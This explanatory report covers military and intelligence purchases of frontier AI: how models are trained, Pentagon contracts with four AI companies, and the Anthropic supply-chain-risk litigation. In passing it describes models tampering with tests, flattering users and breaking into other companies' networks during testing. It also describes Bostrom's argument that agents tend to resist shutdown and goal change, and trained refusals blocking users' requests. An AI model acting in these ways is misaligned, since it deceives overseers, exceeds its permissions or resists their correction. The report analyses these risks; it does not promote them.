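# Military and intelligence funding of AI for combat, deception and surveillance

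## What would it mean for a military AI to have goals unlike an assistant's?

Military and intelligence AI is software that armed forces and intelligence services buy or build to find targets, steer weapons, break into computer networks, mislead adversaries and watch people. Much of it is narrow, such as a program that can only pick vehicles out of drone footage. In recent years the same buyers have also paid for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which cost a great deal to train and come from a few companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since that year) signed agreements with four of these companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They mainly sell assistants, which they train to have "assistant goals", roughly to help the user, be honest and avoid serious harm.

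Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a system that capable could in principle have quite different goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His deliberately silly examples include an AI that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever. More intelligence would make the sand-counter better at counting, but that would not give it a reason to stop. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth must feel moved by it. Bostrom replied that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral truths. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have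 enough memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

One can accept all of this and still doubt that it matters, because whoever trains a frontier model has to earn back the cost. Customers pay for systems that do what they ask, and nobody would pay for one that counts grains of sand. On this view, companies will build helpful assistants, and nobody will build the other systems that Bostrom's thesis allows. The thesis can't refute this objection because it concerns only what is logically possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that he isn't claiming it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal.

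Bostrom suggested that if an artificial agent's designers are competent, we can predict something about the agent from who will build it and what goals they will want it to have. Armed forces are the obvious buyers to consider, because they want things that office workers don't ask of a chatbot and have the money to pay for them. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) puts the Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2026 at $1 trillion. One objection is that an officer who wants a bridge destroyed may be best served by a very good assistant that helps people destroy bridges. Whether this objection holds depends on what it takes for a system to have a different goal, as opposed to a different job, and answering that requires knowing roughly how these systems are made.

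### How a frontier model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers have the model repeatedly guess the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each guess is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. In the sentence "The convoy crossed the river by the bridge", a model that gave "bridge" a probability of 0.6 gets a penalty of about 0.5, and one that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the penalty.

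Pretraining produces a model that continues text. The model has learned a great deal about bridges, rivers and convoys, but it isn't yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or it may write five more questions, because the text it learned from also includes lists of questions. It will continue a fraudulent email as fluently as a sermon.

Post-training turns this into a product. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen body of data, here sample conversations in which an assistant responds well. Then comes reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In one common version people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and that prediction serves as the reward. In another the reward comes from a check that a machine can run, such as whether a piece of code passes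 its tests. Developers often subtract a charge for drifting too far from the model they started with, so that the quantity being maximised is

reward − β × drift

where β sets how heavily drift counts. Refusals come out of this stage too: the model learns to decline certain requests because declining them earned more reward.

The economic objection is weaker than it first looks, because a buyer who can get hold of a pretrained model pays only for the later stage of training when it wants an unusual goal. Pretraining is much the same whatever the developers want the model for, and it has usually taken most of the computing, though reinforcement learning's share has been growing. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but that is less clear for a model that starts from human writing. Even if the model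 only imitates human values, a developer who wanted it to pursue nothing but counting sand would have to train it away from a very human starting point.

### Four places where a purpose can sit

When people call a military AI's purpose violent, they may mean its training objective, the rules on what it may do, a user's instruction, or the goals the model has actually come to pursue. These can differ. For example, an army engineer might give an ordinary assistant a list of nine bridges, with their spans, load limits and nearby fords, and ask it to rank them as targets by how long the loss of each would delay an armoured brigade.

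The training objective is the quantity that training rewarded. For this assistant, it was something like "answers that people and automatic checks score highly", with no reference to bridges or army brigades.

The rules determine whether the engineer gets an answer. They include the contract, the supplier's usage policy, standing instructions placed before every conversation, software filters, and the refusals that the model learned in post-training, so rules and training overlap somewhat. Suppliers vary in how firmly they can hold customers to the written rules. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a company that contracts directly with the Pentagon has different leverage from one whose model sits inside another contractor's platform.

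In this example, the violent goal comes entirely from the engineer's instruction. If the engineer returns the next day and asks the assistant to rank the same nine bridges by how urgently they need repair after a flood, it does much the same analysis for the opposite purpose, without pressing for the strike. A system trained with a reward for destroying bridges would have no reason to switch when the engineer asked, because nothing in its training gave weight to the engineer's wishes.

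This is close to how armed forces have already used a commercial assistant. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's model, to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the strikes on Iran in February 2026. The Brennan Center, the law and policy institute that published their report, describes Claude as part of the Maven Smart System, a military platform for sifting surveillance data, where it speeds up target analysis and simulates battlefield scenarios. Even in a use this grave, as far as these accounts go, the purpose came from the instructions Claude was given.

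What a model actually comes to pursue is by far the hardest of the four to establish. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A model rewarded for answers that people like may learn to be useful or to flatter, and one rewarded when code passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) mentions disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Incidents like these don't reveal what the models were pursuing, if "pursuing" is even the right word, but they do show that "assistant" describes how a company trained a system more reliably than it describes everything the system will do.

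The goals a system ends up with also matter in practice. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, including staying in operation and keeping their goals unaltered, because both help with nearly any other goal. If he is right, a capable system trained for an outcome could treat an instruction to stop quite differently from one trained to do what its user asks.

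### Three grades of distance

Some military systems differ from a commercial assistant much more than others. The three grades below measure how far a system's training has moved from an assistant's goals.

| Grade | What changes | What training rewards | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission change | The rules: the same assistant may do more, or refuses less | Helping the user, as before | A company's public chatbot declines to work out how much explosive would drop a bridge. The copy on a military network answers. |
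| Specialised assistant | Knowledge and skills, through further training on military or intelligence material | Helping the user, within a military trade | A navy fine-tunes a model on twenty years of sonar reports. Sailors ask it what a contact might be, and it replies in the navy's own format. |
| Non-assistant objective | The training objective itself | An outcome, such as winning an engagement | A planning system plays millions of simulated campaigns and earns a point for every day it delays the enemy's column. Nobody puts questions to it. |

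In unclear cases, how the reward is calculated can help show whether a system is an assistant. If the reward depends on what a user asked for, the system is still some kind of assistant, however grim the request. Its objective is not an assistant's if the reward depends on the state of the world or a simulator, regardless of what a user said.

Some systems are still hard to classify. Companies already train frontier assistants on outcomes, such as whether their code passes its tests. Those models remain assistants by this criterion, because the request determines which outcome counts. An assistant trained for a very long time on war games, with victory as the reward, would be a borderline case. Even an ordinary assistant, if told to keep an enemy column north of a river for a week and given control of some drones, may behave for that week much like a system trained to do nothing else. The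 difference is that the assistant's goal comes from the instruction, and a new instruction should remove it.

The grades measure neither harm nor intelligence. A permission change to a widely used assistant could contribute to far more deaths than a non-assistant controller that steers one type of interceptor. Programs trained purely to win, such as chess engines, have existed for a long time, and Bostrom's thesis wasn't needed to show that they were possible. The dispute between his thesis and the economic objection is only about systems that combine frontier-level general ability with a non-assistant objective.

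### Why the public evidence is partial

Placing a real system in one of these grades requires knowing how it was trained, and outsiders seldom know that. Some of the work is classified. Toh and Ayoub note that Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may keep part or all of their AI spending secret, and that the military's inventories of AI systems are also secret. The unclassified work alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023.

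The government redacts parts of the contracts it does release. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the four frontier companies. Later versions of the agreements add deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight" in an OpenAI amendment of February 2026. Even the readable pages can be misleading. In two documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep its model's refusals to a minimum, but the Pentagon and OpenAI then said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. The missing descriptions of deliverables are the most serious loss here, because a description of what a company must build might hint at what it trained the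 system to do.

The type of contract can also make it hard to find out which firm built a system. The Pentagon buys much of its experimental AI through "other transaction agreements", which are binding deals outside the standard federal rules for contracts and grants. Congress introduced them in 1989 to attract firms that avoid government work. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, shows that the Pentagon's use of them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024 (for all kinds of technology, not only AI). About half of the prototype money in fiscal 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of firms that deal with the Pentagon through a manager. The vendor on record may then be the manager, which passes most of the money on to members.

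Until recently, disclosure law was also unclear about whether these agreements had to be published. A 2006 statute requires agencies to publish their awards on USAspending.gov, but it neither lists other transaction agreements nor excludes them, and the Treasury and the White House budget office interpreted it differently. In the testimony *Federal Information Transparency*, GAO director Arkin (2026) counted $77.5 billion of such Pentagon agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2025 that were missing from the site. The Pentagon had reported them, but in SAM.gov, a procurement database that fewer people consult.

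In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, the journalist Jack Poulson describes a $3.5 million deal with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command that drew almost no public notice, and adds that viewing the record now requires a login. He also found that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's 2025 agreement. The $200 million that most coverage quoted was the contract ceiling, the most the deal could pay out. Treating ceilings as spending therefore leads to large overestimates of these programmes, and a search limited to the main public website will miss some of them.

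Part of this is due to change. In September 2026 the president signed the Stop Secret Spending Act, which extends federal disclosure requirements to other transaction agreements, according to the local news site FingerLakes1.com's *President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials* (2026). Agencies have three years to comply, according to *Congress demands federal agencies reveal hidden spending deals*, QuorumCivic's summary of the bill, and annual reports must cover any spending that stays undisclosed and give the reasons, such as classification. Spending records give amounts and recipients, though, and will rarely describe what a system's training rewarded.

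## What has the Pentagon bought from the frontier AI companies?

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office was initially looking for assistants. It wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself, such as searching a database, opening the right files and filling in a form. The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning that the Pentagon would start from products already on the market.

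OpenAI had received its award a month before the other three. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the work would go beyond the language models the Pentagon already had and prototype agents, which the outlet compared to virtual personal assistants for mundane tasks. OpenAI described a mostly administrative pilot that would improve how service members and their families get health care, make purchasing data easier to examine and support cyber defence. The Pentagon's award notice was broader, covering "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The two accounts are compatible, since a prototype agreement leaves much of what gets built to be decided later, but OpenAI's made the project sound far more civilian.

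The OpenAI agreement runs for two years, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), though it was originally a one-year deal. The award record on HigherGov, a site that republishes federal procurement data, shows that the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. At the end of March 2026, a month after OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks, the Pentagon had still committed only the $2 million that Poulson found. The Pentagon may have paid for the classified work through other contracts.

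### What the released contracts require

The roughly 400 pages that The Intercept reported on in September 2026 describe an arrangement closer to a joint research project than a software licence. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Under an information-sharing provision in all four agreements, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. In return, the Pentagon may brief them on missions and threats, show them its plans for adopting AI, and give them benchmark datasets for military uses. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI.

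The benchmark datasets matter most for the question of goals. A benchmark is a set of test problems with a way to score the answers. Suppose the Pentagon gives a company 2,000 old intelligence reports, each paired with the conclusion that later proved right. Testing a model on them would measure its skill without changing it. But the company could also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would make the model better at intelligence analysis in particular and turn it into a specialised assistant. The contracts' stated purposes include informing the "development / release of technologies", which fits either use.

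The Pentagon's hope that the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems is ambiguous in the same way. Refinement could mean further training, or adjusting the software around a model after its users complain. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI say they place on autonomous weapons, because both had already signed up to work on "autonomous systems". She is right that they had already signed up, but that phrase could describe a model that helps an engineer debug a drone's software or one that steers the drone, and the legible parts of the contracts don't show which the Pentagon meant.

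Engineers and policy staff from all four companies also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imagined crisis move by move. The companies also supply "risk forecasting", or predictions of what could go wrong with the next generation of their own models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called this a conflict of interest and said that independent assessors should do the work. Her objection is strong where the forecasts inform rules for the companies' own products. But it's less clear who could replace the companies entirely, because they are the first to know what an unreleased model can do.

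An amendment of February 27, 2026 put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Under the same amendment, OpenAI will embed engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system. These engineers may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a given region or field, but the clause does not show how many have gone or what they did there.

The government redacted much of the rest of that amendment, including every word under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". (The disputed draft defined Mission Models as models designed for national security use with "minimal refusal rates".) The Intercept found no counterpart to OpenAI's redacted "System Oversight" section in the Google and xAI papers. This is weak evidence that Google and xAI have laxer terms, because OpenAI's section is in its classified-network amendment and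 The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

### The move onto classified networks

On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements with eight companies to run commercial AI on its classified networks. The morning's press release listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, according to an update to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) gives the earlier figure of seven. The War Department's official text, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight. Senator Warren's office (2026) also counted eight in a July letter complaining that the Pentagon does not tell Congress or the public how it uses the tools.

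Not all eight companies supply frontier models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described them as a mix of open-source developers, makers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have their own frontier models, while Reflection is a start-up that makes open models and Oracle mostly rents out computing. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which hold secret data, and at Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most classified systems. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts on the day of the announcement, according to Breaking Defense, and the Pentagon gave no prices or dates.

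OpenAI has published part of its agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety filters and can update them. The company ruled out supplying models without safety training or installing them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as drones. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that intelligence agencies could not use the models unless the parties modified the contract. This is the supplier's own account, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, OpenAI put an assistant onto the classified networks with most of its commercial training intact.

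Anthropic is missing from the list because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over contractual limits on use. Its model Claude was already running on classified networks, including inside the Maven targeting platform, so the Pentagon had to replace it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers, and that the Maven part had moved months before. Michael had an incentive to make the switch sound easy. But if he was even roughly right, the Pentagon could swap one company's model for another's within months. That would have been much harder if the work had depended on years of military training specific to Claude, so the Pentagon had apparently been buying general ability that several companies sell.

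### GenAI.mil and the paperwork of a very large organisation

Far more people use these models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. It opened on December 9, 2025, with one product, Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that staff saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and that some people in one Army office wondered whether somebody was hacking them. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT, and a government version of xAI's Grok. Both are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive information that isn't classified.

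Making a military version of ChatGPT took from February to August, and the work officials described to reporters was on security. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that one defence agency builds a computing environment separate from the commercial service, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. User data stays inside that environment and is not used for training. The press release lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses, and an OpenAI official suggested reconciling supply and maintenance records. The Pentagon mentioned market research by purchasing staff as a use for Grok. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), staff can also set up ChatGPT Mil for recurring jobs such as filling in travel forms.

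Officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they don't want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat. OpenAI said this is partly because ChatGPT needs a good connection and a lot of computing power, and a battlefield may have neither. The Pentagon is looking at other tools for combat.

The Pentagon counted 1.3 million GenAI.mil users in May 2026 and 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of about 3 million. The count includes anyone who has ever used the platform, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told everyone in the department to log in, so it is a better measure of the platform's reach than of its usefulness.

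### What officials make of the tools

The evidence on usefulness is mainly anecdotal, and it conflicts. At a conference in September 2026, one official told Vincent that they now refuse to look at a team member's work unless it has gone through AI at least once. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. This second official complained about the system around the model, saying that GenAI.mil has no interface that other software can use, that it can't access the official's inbox, and that the official couldn't build agents with it. Yet the Pentagon says staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. The Pentagon may be counting saved sets of instructions as agents, while the official may have meant programs that can act across several systems.

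Michael reported that people working on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. Two months later, Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, told a forum that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and had taken a huge burden off analysts (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He said automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", though AI does speed up research and searching. He did not separate large language models from other systems when he praised target recognition, so it's hard to know how much credit the frontier companies deserve. Keith Hardiman, an Air Force technology official at the same event, called AI an enabler and not a replacement, and gave personnel and logistics management as examples.

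None of these people offered measurements, but their remarks are consistent with a general-purpose assistant that armed forces have connected to their systems with varying success. Damchik's complaint about analysis suggests one reason to want more than that.

### Reading secrets and learning from them

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the models could until then process such data but not be trained on it.

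Reading usually works through a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, which Fortune (2026) describes in a report on companies that build such systems for secret material. An analyst asks a question. Software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and places them in front of the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer that draws on them. In outline,

answer = *f*(text supplied, parameters)

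and retrieval changes only the first term. The secret report is in the supplied text for as long as the software keeps it there, and the model's parameters are the same afterwards as before.

Training changes the second term, the model's parameters. A company would adjust them so that the model better predicts the text of thousands of classified reports, as in the pretraining described earlier, or reward the model for good answers about the reports. Every later user of that copy could then draw on what it learned. The model might also learn things that no single passage contains, such as how analysts weigh a doubtful source or what a certain kind of site looks like before a missile test. But training makes security harder. Retrieval software can check a user's clearance before it fetches a document, but once a model has been trained on a report, there is no simple way to hide the report's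 contents from only some users.

Under the plan, training would take place in accredited data centres on a separate copy of the model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. The Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. There is no public sign that training on classified data has begun, but this is weak evidence because the work would be secret. The blacked-out text on Mission Models is one place it might be mentioned.

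Even if the plan goes ahead, the result would still be an assistant, provided that its training rewards good answers to an analyst's questions.

### Government versions and the companies' own rulebooks

Companies were already selling separate government versions before ChatGPT Mil. ChatGPT Gov, from early 2025, is a customised version that agencies can run in Microsoft's government cloud, with extra administrative controls. Anthropic at first changed only its contracts, adding exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. Its restrictions on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

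Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models, for national security customers working in classified environments. It said the models refuse less when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to security agencies, and are more skilled with cybersecurity data. Anthropic didn't explain how it made these changes, but it probably trained the models further, because changing standing instructions or filters can reduce refusals but wouldn't improve a model's grasp of a dialect. The company still offers the models on its product page, *Claude for government*.

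Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, but Anthropic's appears not to apply, or not fully, to Claude Gov, its model for security agencies. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026, January version) applies to "mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic adds that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. The passage does not name Claude Gov, but a model open only to people in classified environments is hardly general-access. Anthropic promises to keep evaluating how specialised models can meet the constitution's core objectives, and it said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. However, outsiders have no published text against which to check Claude Gov's behaviour.

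OpenAI's position is less clear. OpenAI says some of the commitments in its equivalent document, the Model Spec, concern how the company deploys its models. In one, it promises never to use system messages (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) to intentionally compromise a model's objectivity in "first-party deployments like ChatGPT". ChatGPT Mil is an OpenAI product with the ChatGPT name, but it runs in a walled-off environment on a Pentagon platform, so it is debatable whether it counts as first-party. That could matter to an officer who asks it to compare two suppliers or two plans.

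### Where the products fall on the three grades

The best evidence on refusals by the products on GenAI.mil comes from a February article. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Google and xAI had removed some model-level restrictions. It also reported that OpenAI was offering the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. The version that went live in August may differ.

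| Product | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Gov, ChatGPT Mil | At most a permission change | The commercial assistant in a more secure place |
| Gemini and Grok on GenAI.mil | Permission change | Fewer restrictions, no reported change of purpose |
| Claude under the intelligence exceptions | Permission change | The contract allows more, and the model is the same |
| Claude Gov | Probably a specialised assistant | New skills that looser rules would not produce |
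| OpenAI Mission Models | Unclear, perhaps a specialised assistant | "Refinement" for national security, details redacted |
| Models trained on classified data | Specialised assistant, if built | Military knowledge, with users still asking the questions |
| Other models on classified networks | Unclear | Little public information on how they were adapted |

Agentic workflows don't need a separate row, because an agent that works overnight matching spare parts to broken helicopters is still doing a task that a logistics officer assigned.

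No product in the table is known to have a non-assistant objective. Mission Models is the entry most likely to change. In the disputed draft, OpenAI was to test and refine these models on "national security problem sets", with no description of the problems. If the models are typically scored on how well they answer analysts' questions, they are specialised assistants. If they are typically scored on whether they win simulated campaigns, they would be much closer to the third grade, and the published pages don't rule that out.

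## Who decides what a military model may refuse?

A prohibition in a contract binds the customer but doesn't change the software, while a trained refusal can block uses that the contract allows. A supplier may also keep enough access to a deployed model to change it or switch it off. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over two prohibitions in a contract. Much of the argument since then has been about trained refusals and remote access, which officials and judges haven't always distinguished from the contract's terms.

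### From two prohibitions to a ban

Federal judge Rita Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for them, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and launches a strike by itself. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then one of the 2025 agreements.

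The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", which would let it use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

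The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about whether Claude was able to do the job.

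Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do.

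The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that already relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to comply. About an hour later Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

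### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's argument is about accountability for war. Officers act under civilian command and laws passed by elected legislators, whereas voters can't remove a software executive who forbids an operation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over operational decisions. Michael later gave a specific example in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. An officer with a missile ten minutes away can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Lin treated the same remark as an offer to relax the usage policy. Both readings may be right, because an exception that requires a phone call is more flexible than a flat ban but still involves a company employee in the decision.

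In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government, but some of the Pentagon's critics share part of this concern. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that private corporations should not make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility, including the choice of guardrails.

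Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability. Amodei wrote to Michael that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and that it wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to listen but a weaker one for a lasting prohibition, because the Pentagon tests models itself and might find a later Claude reliable enough.

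The limit on surveillance mostly concerns gaps in the law. Anthropic believed that AI allows kinds of surveillance that legislators did not anticipate. Suppose an agency may lawfully obtain a city's phone-location records and read what residents post online. Analysts might match the two by hand for forty suspects. A model could do it for everyone in the city, and each step would still be lawful. A promise to stay within the law therefore doesn't address Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date.

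It seems right that Congress should fix the law, not a company, but that leaves open what a supplier should do until then. Some of the relevant rules are also the Pentagon's own, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and it can rewrite them without Congress.

There was little doubt that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, as Lin acknowledged, or that Anthropic could decline to sell. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. The lawsuits were about what else the government could do to a company that refused its terms.

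### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under one of them straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin's case concerned section 3252 of the armed forces code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The D.C. Circuit case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function.

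Lin provisionally blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's evidence was that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company can't reach it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Even the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

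The government did not contest this evidence but argued that a future version could contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Michael's memo tied that loss of trust to Anthropic's conduct in the press, so Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying them, had told it that a deal was close, and were later discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity.

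The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. It weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the reasoning quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

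On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, relied on Anthropic's open practice of training restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the quarrel over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

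Whether this counts as a supply chain risk depends on the meaning of the verbs in the statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, sets out the two readings. For the majority, to "manipulate" something is to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" something is to decline to grant it. Under this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so a company with good intentions can still be a supply chain risk.

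Judge Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the same list, so she read it as also meaning subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had deceived nobody, since its restrictions were in the contract. She argued that on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon dislikes would necessarily count as manipulating its product.

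The majority's best argument is that the Pentagon will want new versions of Claude, and Anthropic's training will shape each of them. Anthropic had stressed that it has no "kill switch", and Katsas replied that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A frozen model gives little assurance to a buyer that has to replace it every few months. But the argument applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train their models and release new ones. Anthropic differed from them in refusing to sign the clause.

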